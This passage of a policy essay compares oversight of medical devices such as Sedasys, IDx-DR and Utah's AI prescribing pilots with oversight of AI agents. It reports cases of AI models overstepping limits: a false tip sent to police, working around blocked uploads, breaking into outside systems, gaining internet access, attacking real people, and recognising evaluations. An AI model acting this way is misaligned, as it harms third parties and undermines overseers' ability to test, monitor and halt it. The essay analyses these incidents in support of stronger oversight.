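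Some anesthesiologists doubted that any count would be enough. Kirk Shelley of Yale told Ready that the anesthesiologist didn't need to be in the room all the time, but that users would always need "a smart guy in the hallway" for situations a machine can't handle. The worry is fair, because a study of 7,430 patients can easily miss an emergency that happens once in 50,000. But it applies equally to the older sedatives, which nurses were already giving without a specialist on site. Sonya Pease, chief medical officer of a company that supplies anesthesia staff to hospitals, suggested as a compromise that hospitals might set up emergency teams for anesthesia like the ones they already have for cardiac arrest. Instead of requiring a named professional, a regulator could require a capable team to arrive within a stated number of minutes, which would also be easier to test in a drill.

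### Home defibrillators

The FDA has removed this kind of barrier before. On September 16, 2004, it cleared the Philips HeartStart Home Defibrillator for sale without a prescription. The device treats sudden cardiac arrest with an electric shock. It reads the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock may correct, so the user doesn't have to interpret the rhythm.

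People could already buy the same device for home use with a prescription, according to ScienceBlog's *FDA Clears Over-the-Counter Sale of Defibrillator*, so Philips could show what happened when ordinary people owned one. Innolitics' *PHILIPS HEARTSTART HOME DEFIBRILLATOR, MODEL M5068A* describes the supporting evidence as performance data from more than 150,000 Philips defibrillators already in the field and a telephone survey of home and business customers. The survey is weak evidence because it depends on who answered and what they remembered. The field data covered the wider product line, so many of those devices were probably in offices and public buildings. Still, Philips could draw on a large market while the prescription requirement was in force, whereas Ethicon had four hospitals.

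An FDA advisory panel recommended allowing home defibrillators without a prescription in July 2004, after concluding that people could use them safely at home, CBS News reported. The agency allowed use without a prescription only for adults and for children at least 8 years old and weighing at least 55 pounds. It decided just over five months after the application, using a less demanding process than premarket approval that compared the device with one already on the market. The over-the-counter version did not receive premarket approval until June 2019, according to BCBSND's *Automated External Defibrillators for Home Use*.

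The prescription was also an easier condition to give up than an anesthesiologist on site. The prescribing doctor would not be in the house when someone collapsed, so could not notice or correct a fault. Removing the prescription changed who could buy the device, but hardly changed who would be there to use it. A person in cardiac arrest also has much less to lose from a machine's mistake than a healthy person having a routine colonoscopy. Someone in cardiac arrest will almost certainly die without treatment, so a clumsy attempt at a shock is usually better than none.

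Evidence that people can use a device safely doesn't show that it will help them. *Home Use of Automated External Defibrillators for Sudden Cardiac Arrest* (Bardy et al., 2008) followed 7,001 people who had survived a heart attack. Those who received a home defibrillator died about as often as those who did not, partly because few arrests happened at home with someone there to respond. The FDA's decision was about whether a doctor had to approve the purchase, and nothing in the trial suggests that a prescription would have made the device more effective.

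### An eye test that no clinician reads

In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device of its kind to give a screening result without requiring a clinician to interpret the image as well. The FDA never imposed a supervision condition on the system, so there was none to lift. Its developer, IDx (now Digital Diagnostics), had tested it without a specialist reader from the start.

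*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes the main trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience with eye imaging and received four hours of training. An independent reading center judged the same patients' eyes from more detailed images. IDx-DR detected 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 percent of those without it. The targets set in advance were 85 and 82.5 percent.

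A trial of 900 people could settle the question because the relevant errors were common. The system missed the disease in about 25 of the nearly 200 participants who had it. A trial of 900 sedated patients could not measure the rate of sedation rescues, because it would probably contain none.

A missed case of the disease is less urgent than a patient who stops breathing and has only a few minutes, even though missing 25 cases out of 200 may sound worse than anything in the Sedasys record. The disease usually progresses over years, and a patient with a negative result is supposed to return in 12 months, so a missed case has a good chance of being found at the next test. The misses should also be compared with the alternative of no yearly eye examination at all, which was the situation for about half of Americans with diabetes.

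The FDA also kept the system's task narrow. The algorithm did not change as it processed new patients' photographs, worked with a specified camera, and gave one of two results: see an eye specialist, or come back in a year. If the photographs were too poor to read, it gave no result, and the patient needed another photograph or a specialist. Its approved use excluded people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss and people who had had certain eye treatments. These limits replaced much of the supervision a clinician would otherwise have provided.

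The company also accepted liability for the system's errors and carried malpractice insurance, which is close to what Pasquale recommends when a machine replaces a professional. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI should bear this kind of liability. The developer's liability mattered to primary care doctors, who would otherwise have been answerable for a diagnosis they weren't trained to check. However, the FDA based its authorization on the trial and the limits on use. Liability can compensate a patient and give the developer a reason to be careful, but a regulator can't learn from it how often the machine is wrong.

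Even so, doctors were slow to adopt the test. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for autonomous diabetic eye screening between 2018 and June 2023, including claims for competitors of IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore). The claims may undercount tests, because a dedicated billing code had existed only since 2021 and some clinics don't bill for the test separately. Use has also probably grown since the count ended. But nearly 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, so even if the claims missed nine out of ten tests, there was only about one test for every 200 diagnosed people in more than five years.

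A clinic that wanted the eye test didn't need to hire a specialist or keep one on site. It still had to buy a camera, find time to take the photographs and see enough patients with diabetes for a modest fee to cover the cost. The test's slow uptake makes it less likely that Sedasys would have sold well if the FDA had dropped the on-site requirement.

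## How far the medical cases resemble AI agents

IDx had limited its eye test to one kind of photograph and two possible results, so the FDA could authorize it for use without a clinician interpreting the images. By contrast, people buy AI agents because they can do many kinds of tasks. The same agent may reorganize a company's files and then answer its customers' email.

Four things made Sedasys and the insulin pumps possible to supervise:

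1. The device had one fixed task.
2. A failure usually showed up in something the device already measured, such as oxygen saturation or glucose.
3. The designers knew a safe action to fall back on, such as stopping the propofol.
4. The machine behaved in use much as it had in trials.

Agents lack some of these because of what they are, and others only because of how people set them up.

### One fixed task

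Sedasys gave one drug during two procedures, so the FDA's reviewers could list what might go wrong and check how the machine handled each danger. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that nobody can write such a list for an agent, because developers build it to choose its own steps across many uses. Testing long sequences of actions is also expensive, and they think most organizations that deploy agents could not afford to do it thoroughly.

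An operator can still give an agent a small job. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to stock it, set prices and make a profit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

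The job was the same in both offices, but the customers were different. A sedated patient can't persuade a pump to give a larger dose. Some people with insulin pumps came closer by entering false meals to get more insulin, but the pump responded to a number rather than an argument. An agent that takes requests from the public can meet a new argument with every customer, so a short job description does little to limit what can happen. A fixed spending cap would have limited the loss whatever the customers said, much as Sedasys had a maximum infusion rate that clinicians couldn't override.

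### Failures that look like success

On July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records, labeled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

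Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right, but the impact here was minimal because of the website's spam screening, not human supervision of the model. A detective or a grieving family who took the tip seriously could have lost days on it.

No sensor reading would have set off an alarm, because the page loaded, the form went through and the model completed the task it had made up. When a sedation machine gives too much propofol, the patient's breathing changes, and the machine measures breathing. Here the statement was false and the website was real, and no sensor can detect either. Someone who read the session record could have spotted the problem immediately. The 81 days cover both the time Anthropic took to notice it and the time it took to tell the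 police.

Other agent failures are easier to see. If an agent breaks a program, automatic tests may fail within seconds. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that this makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that in other fields checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Even in software, a passing test can mislead, much as a steady oxygen reading can. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests.

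### What stopping can and cannot undo

When a patient stopped breathing, Sedasys stopped the propofol, and the drug wore off within minutes. If an AI agent tidying a shared folder starts deleting the wrong files, a supervisor can halt it and restore everything, provided the company keeps a backup. But if the agent emails a confidential report to the wrong customer, halting it can only prevent further emails. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, draw the same contrast between a code repository, which its owners can restore, and a sent message, which stays public. They write that a checkpoint after a payment or delivery is too late.

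To estimate how common such actions are, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, from customers who build on its models. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, but at that rate an agent would take an irreversible action about once in every 125. The figure is rough. Claude classified the calls, the researchers could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version.

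Stopping an agent can also do harm. If someone halts it halfway through moving customer records, two databases may disagree. Stopping propofol during a colonoscopy could also be the wrong response to low blood pressure, but a doctor knows the few likely causes. The person supervising an agent may first have to find out what it was doing.

Sedasys would not give propofol without an oxygen supply. AI agents sometimes carry on when something they need is missing. Anthropic says most of the unintended actions it reported in October 2026 were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's own offices. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user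 to decide what to do.

That example suggests a safe action doesn't have to come from the agent. An organization can have the agent work on copies of files, and can hold its outgoing messages until someone has checked them. A coding agent under those limits, unlike an agent that can send email and make payments by itself, is quite like Sedasys, because the supervisor can stop it at almost any point and lose little but time.

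Buyers may find it hard to tell which kind they are getting. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, but only 6 made clear where a checkpoint would stop the agent, and only 2 made clear how to recover from a bad action. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and developers may have controls they don't describe in public. Still, most of these documents fall short of what the FDA recommends for a closed-loop device's fallback mode.

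### Tests that a model may recognize

Sedasys could not detect whether it was in a trial, although the people around it knew. People can behave differently once a trial ends, as many 670G wearers did, but an insulin pump that received the same glucose readings at home as in a trial would calculate the same dose.

Researchers can't assume this of an AI model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the term evaluation awareness for cases where a model recognizes that it is being tested. AISI warns that the model may then change its behavior, which makes the results less reliable. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered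 whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of the episodes in a pre-release test.

This could make safety evidence much weaker. Suppose an agent does nothing harmful in 3,000 test episodes. If it acts the same way in use, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that it does harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes. But suppose that in 96 percent of the test episodes, the agent considered whether it was being tested. A regulator who trusted just the other 120 episodes could conclude only that the rate of harm was probably below 1 in 40.

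This count is deliberately pessimistic. A model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would have, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show how often its behavior changed. Suspicion of a test may also have affected the remaining 120 episodes, because a model may not write down everything that affects its actions. The FDA could make the Sedasys rescue study more informative by adding patients, but adding tests that the model may recognize mostly gives a more precise measurement of how it behaves in tests.

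A model can also make the opposite mistake, taking real people for part of a test. During one of AISI's security evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers therefore recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

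### Approving one command at a time

The human side of the comparison is much closer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Like a clinical alarm, each request interrupts someone who is busy and is nearly always harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which the company calls approval fatigue.

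Users approve 97 percent of these requests. That doesn't prove they are careless, since a perfectly attentive user would do the same if 97 percent of the commands were fine. The same users don't approve everything, as they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. But they probably reject many of those plans because they want something different, not because the plans are dangerous.

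Anthropic ran an experiment that gives better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also tested the same commands on its "auto mode" classifier, which automatically reviews each action before it runs. The table is calculated from the totals and disagreements that Anthropic reports.

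| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. Testers did worse as sessions went on, rejecting about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

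The 116 commands that the classifier missed matter most for supervision, because a human backup would need to catch them. The testers caught 6, or about 5 percent. Requiring a person to approve every command, in addition to using the classifier, would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, which is too small a gain to justify interrupting someone dozens of times a day. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases, with an explanation of the concern, might do much better, but the experiment did not test that.

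Real users may not be quite this inattentive. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that people could safely let its agent run for longer. A high catch rate is useful only if the classifier doesn't also block a lot of harmless work. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10 percent of sessions included a block, which seems tolerable.

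Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

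On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, in effect lifting its own supervision condition. It had tested whether the classifier was at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests. That standard is easy to meet if the average user catches only one dangerous command in seven. Johnson & Johnson and the FDA had also disagreed about what Sedasys should be compared with. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

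People with insulin pumps who got tired of alarms switched off the automation and lost its benefits. Programmers who get tired of an agent's permission requests tend to switch off the supervision instead, which removes the protection but lets them keep using the agent. Before the default changed, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. Agent users therefore have less reason than pump wearers to complain about badly designed supervision.

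### What experience does to supervisors

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, with a median length of around 45 seconds.

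The company's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble. That would be sensible, much as an anesthesiologist doesn't question every adjustment but checks when the patient's breathing sounds wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical because experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent, and Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. The study doesn't show how many dangerous actions users let through. People who reach 750 sessions are likely to be more skilled and enthusiastic than those who gave up after 20, so the trend may partly reflect which users stayed.

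Humans supervise AI agents less on harder tasks. Among tool calls from Anthropic's business customers, 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex tasks and 73 percent overall. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes counted a human as involved when none was. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this helps only when the model detects its own uncertainty, which the model that wrote to the Philadelphia police apparently did not do.

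Mitchell and colleagues expect supervision to get worse with time, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its user falls back on shortcuts. The user also gets less practice as the agent does more of the work, and eventually no longer knows enough to judge that work. Developers commonly train models on people's feedback, so careless supervision could also affect the next model. Sedasys did not have this last problem because it did not learn from the nurses who used it.

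The position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence is good for some claims and thin for others. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which supports the claim about fatigue but doesn't show that people lose skill over months. The colonoscopy studies on that question have conflicting results. The rise in interruptions counts slightly against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention.

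The paper's most useful observation for the medical comparison is that an agent's user is trying to get their own work done while also judging whether each step is safe. Most people who supervise agents would therefore fail the Sedasys panel's requirement that the person watching have no other task. Training them to recognize dangerous commands would not give them more time to look for them.

### Records and halts

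Software is far easier to supervise than a clinic in one respect, because an AI company can keep the full text of what its agents did and later search it for a danger that nobody had thought of at the time. A hospital can't replay last year's colonoscopies to see whether a nurse missed a pause in breathing.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts after finding that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. A configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

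Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 77 working years, so the reviewer has to be another AI system. In this case, the reviewer is from the same family as the models under review and may share their blind spots. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, but even with the records, Anthropic identified it only in August because an earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts.

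Software can also stop an action before it takes effect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an Anthropic classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags either one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. According to the FDA, Sedasys was weaker in this respect because it did not block an extra dose when the patient's oxygen was low.

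But companies don't always use this ability quickly. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to a case at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run didn't end until two and a half hours after the review began. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 900 more actions in that time. By contrast, when a patient stopped breathing, Sedasys stopped the propofol first and left the clinician to decide whether to restart it.

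## Oversight rules for AI agents judged against the medical record

Since January 2026, Utah has run pilots that let AI systems take part in prescribing drugs. A doctor approves every prescription at first, and the state loosens this requirement as results come in. These pilots are the closest link between the medical cases and AI agents, because the machine acts through software but a medical regulator helps set the terms. Legislators and AI companies are also writing rules for general agents. The same questions apply to all of these rules: who supervises, whether they can notice and stop a fault, what the rule covers, who collects the evidence, what result changes the rule, and who bears the cost.

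### Utah's prescribing pilots

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company and one product if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The relaxation can last up to 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Doctronic was the first company to get such an agreement for prescriptions. Its AI renews about 190 common drugs that a doctor has already prescribed. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label and pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) had doctors approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before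 it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every renewal after it went to the pharmacy, and then they would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The section on these reviews listed measures, such as how often doctors agreed with the AI, but no passing scores.

The state has since tightened the first stage. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move. If there were ten groups, they would require 2,500 prescriptions in total instead of 250. The change is sensible, because an AI that renews birth control safely may still make mistakes with heart drugs. The FDA's rescue study for Sedasys, by contrast, would have combined two procedures with different risks. Utah also took two drugs off Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can cause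 them.

Nolla Health's system, which began issuing prescriptions in October 2026, goes further by choosing a new treatment. It picks from preapproved topical acne treatments, using photographs of the face and answers to set questions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports three stages of oversight. In the first, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week.

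The office's FAQ describes stricter terms. Two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, a pilot needs at least 95 percent agreement between the AI and doctors over hundreds of cases, and no missed "hard stops", the rules that block patients such as minors and pregnant women. Later reviews are weekly and then monthly, covering at least 10 percent of prescriptions. The FAQ may describe the state's general model rather than Nolla's exact terms. The difference matters because a system can fail to reach the agreement rate required for reduced supervision, but it will reach a required number of patients just by operating long enough.

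The clearest criterion is in Utah's agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. A summary from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the required agreement rate as more than 98 percent for the first 250 requests (at most 4 disagreements) and more than 99 percent for the next 1,000 (at most 9).

Utah also tightens supervision after a severe adverse event. According to the FAQ, the company must report the event within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing by itself, and doctors go back to approving every prescription.

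### What the early results can show

In May 2026, Doctronic published results from its first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases.

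The 97 percent figure is too generous. The second doctor apparently reviewed only the nine of every 100 recommendations that the first had not approved, and approved about six of them. If the other 91 weren't rechecked, this review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The 91 percent figure is fairer, and it falls below both Legion's standard and the FAQ's 95 percent. However, some of the nine disagreements reflect a cautious doctor rather than a bad recommendation. Since two doctors often disagree about hard cases, doctors themselves might fail a 98 percent standard.

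Doctors also judged 31 percent of the AI's clinical escalations to be overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. This change might help patients, but it would make the earlier results weaker evidence about the new version. The FDA avoided this problem with the IDx-DR eye test by authorizing an algorithm that did not change in use.

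About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses.

Small pilots can't rule out uncommon errors. Even if doctors find no harmful errors in Nolla's first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 500 clean cases, that upper limit falls to 0.6 percent. That may be acceptable for an acne cream that can irritate the skin, but not for a drug that can stop the heart if misused.

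There is even less evidence on hard stops, because only patients who should be blocked test them. If 10 of the first 100 patients were ineligible and the system caught all 10, it could still be missing as many as one in four ineligible patients. Later sampling may also fail to reveal the problem. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and six are harmful, a random 10 percent sample has a 53 percent chance of including none of the six.

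### Whether Utah's doctors can supervise

In the first stage, the reviewing doctor has the skill to judge a prescription and the authority to stop it before the patient gets the drug, but may not have enough information. Doctronic's reviewers judged renewals on what the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a diagnosis that the patient forgot and the AI did not ask about. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health records. Doctronic points out in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the fair comparison is with a hurried doctor rather than a thorough one.

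Once the AI prescribes by itself, the supervisor can only correct mistakes afterward. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of supervision becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. That is too pessimistic for acne creams, because if a doctor spots an unsuitable cream the next day, the patient can stop using it, usually with no more harm than a rash. The argument applies better to agents that make payments or send messages.

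A licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription, even when no doctor sees it before the pharmacy does. This could make the doctor a moral crumple zone, Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely control. The state reduces this danger by requiring the company to carry insurance or self-insure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm.

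The company also has a financial reason to finish the first stage. Gizmodo reports an initial price of $4 per renewal. If a doctor earns $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each case, the review alone costs $5. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. These companies may not make money until they complete their studies, whereas Ethicon had little to gain from completing its Sedasys studies. This financial pressure could also make their reviewers lenient, and Doctronic's published results came from its own doctors. The state has begun an independent review, and the FAQ describes outside audits of decision records.

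The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made and, according to Fierce Healthcare, called for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That addresses the board's concern about the first stage but not the later ones. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

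Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might be a medical device that needs FDA review. If so, Utah has used its power to regulate medical practice, which the FDA mostly lacks, but may have left the product's federal status unresolved.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has the broadest legal requirement for human oversight. Under Article 14 of its AI Act (2024), developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to do this must be able to:

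- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect unexpected behavior;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 14 requires oversight to suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together they cover three of the four tests of meaningful oversight fairly well: information, skill and authority. Neither specifies how much time an overseer needs or how many systems one person may watch. Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

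Unlike the FDA's 2023 guidance, Article 14 doesn't require evidence that overseers catch faults. A company could therefore supply a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without knowing how often its overseers would press the button in time. Article 14 also has no criterion for lifting the oversight duty, so the duty would continue even after a long record of safe use.

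None of this binds high-risk systems yet. The duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 to systems in listed fields such as education and justice, and in August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including medical devices. The EU has since postponed them, and Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The later date is for AI in regulated products, so a company selling an AI-controlled medical device in Europe has until August 2028 to meet the Act's requirement, although existing device law still applies.

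Many agents may never come under Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify as high-risk, while one that tidies a company's files would not, though it could still do a lot of damage. They also argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once on sale. That was true of Sedasys, but an agent's user can give it new tools and a new job every day.

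Responsibility is also hard to assign. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped fund, point out that the developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and customers may never hear about those weaknesses. Several other companies may have adapted the model in between. An overseer at the end of this chain can have full authority to stop an agent and still not know what to look for.

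### Rules the companies set for themselves

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. This addresses the "persistence" that Anthropic found behind most of its models' unintended actions.

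The code is mainly about how a model should respond to people, so it gives a supervisor authority but doesn't ensure that anyone is watching. Microsoft would also have to train the code into a model, and a model may fail to follow its training, just as a clinician could ignore the warning on Sedasys's label. Restricting a model's access is more like the limit on Sedasys's infusion rate, because a model can't spend money from an account it has no access to. Microsoft had not yet started using the draft for training when it published it, so there are no results to judge. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

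OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, whether or not the model cooperates. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment.

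The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to halt, which may be long after the fault begins. In the OpenAI case described earlier, about 18 minutes passed before a person began to review the agent, and the run continued long after that. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes three or four actions in 35 seconds, but more than 100 in 18 minutes. A fast halt is useful only if someone has clear authority to order it before the investigation is complete.

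OpenAI also requires a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough, and a review before the model moves from research to staff use and then to release. This resembles Utah's stages, but OpenAI collects much of the evidence and makes the decision itself. Delays also hurt OpenAI, so it has a reason to accept weaker evidence than an outside regulator would.

### A proposed law and evaluators inside the labs

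*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law for companies that build the most advanced AI models. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

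The FDA's condition on Sedasys required certain results but could not make Ethicon stay in business long enough to get them. Amodei's waiting period would instead give evaluators time, but if it ended automatically, it would end even if they had learned nothing. At 60 days, it would also be shorter than the 81 days between the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police and the company's report of it. The government's power to block training could make up for this, provided the law specified what finding would justify using it.

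David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Gastroenterologists had the same suspicion about anesthesiologists. Large companies can spread the cost of assessments and delays over far more revenue than newcomers can, so Anthropic could gain from a law that burdens everyone. But unlike the anesthesiologists, Anthropic is proposing restrictions on its own work.

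Two companies have already voluntarily given independent evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can't veto the reports. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

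Access of this kind can change what outsiders conclude. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR guessed that Anthropic was right, but more because the models weren't capable enough than because its safeguards were good. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The manufacturer of Sedasys would have written the first account of any rescue, whereas an embedded evaluator can rely less on the company's version.

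These evaluators can see a great deal, but their main power is to publish. They can warn the company and the public, but they can't stop a training run, and they aren't there to watch each action an agent takes. The anesthesiologist down the hall had nearly the opposite problem, having the skill to step in but not knowing help was needed until someone called.

### The rules side by side

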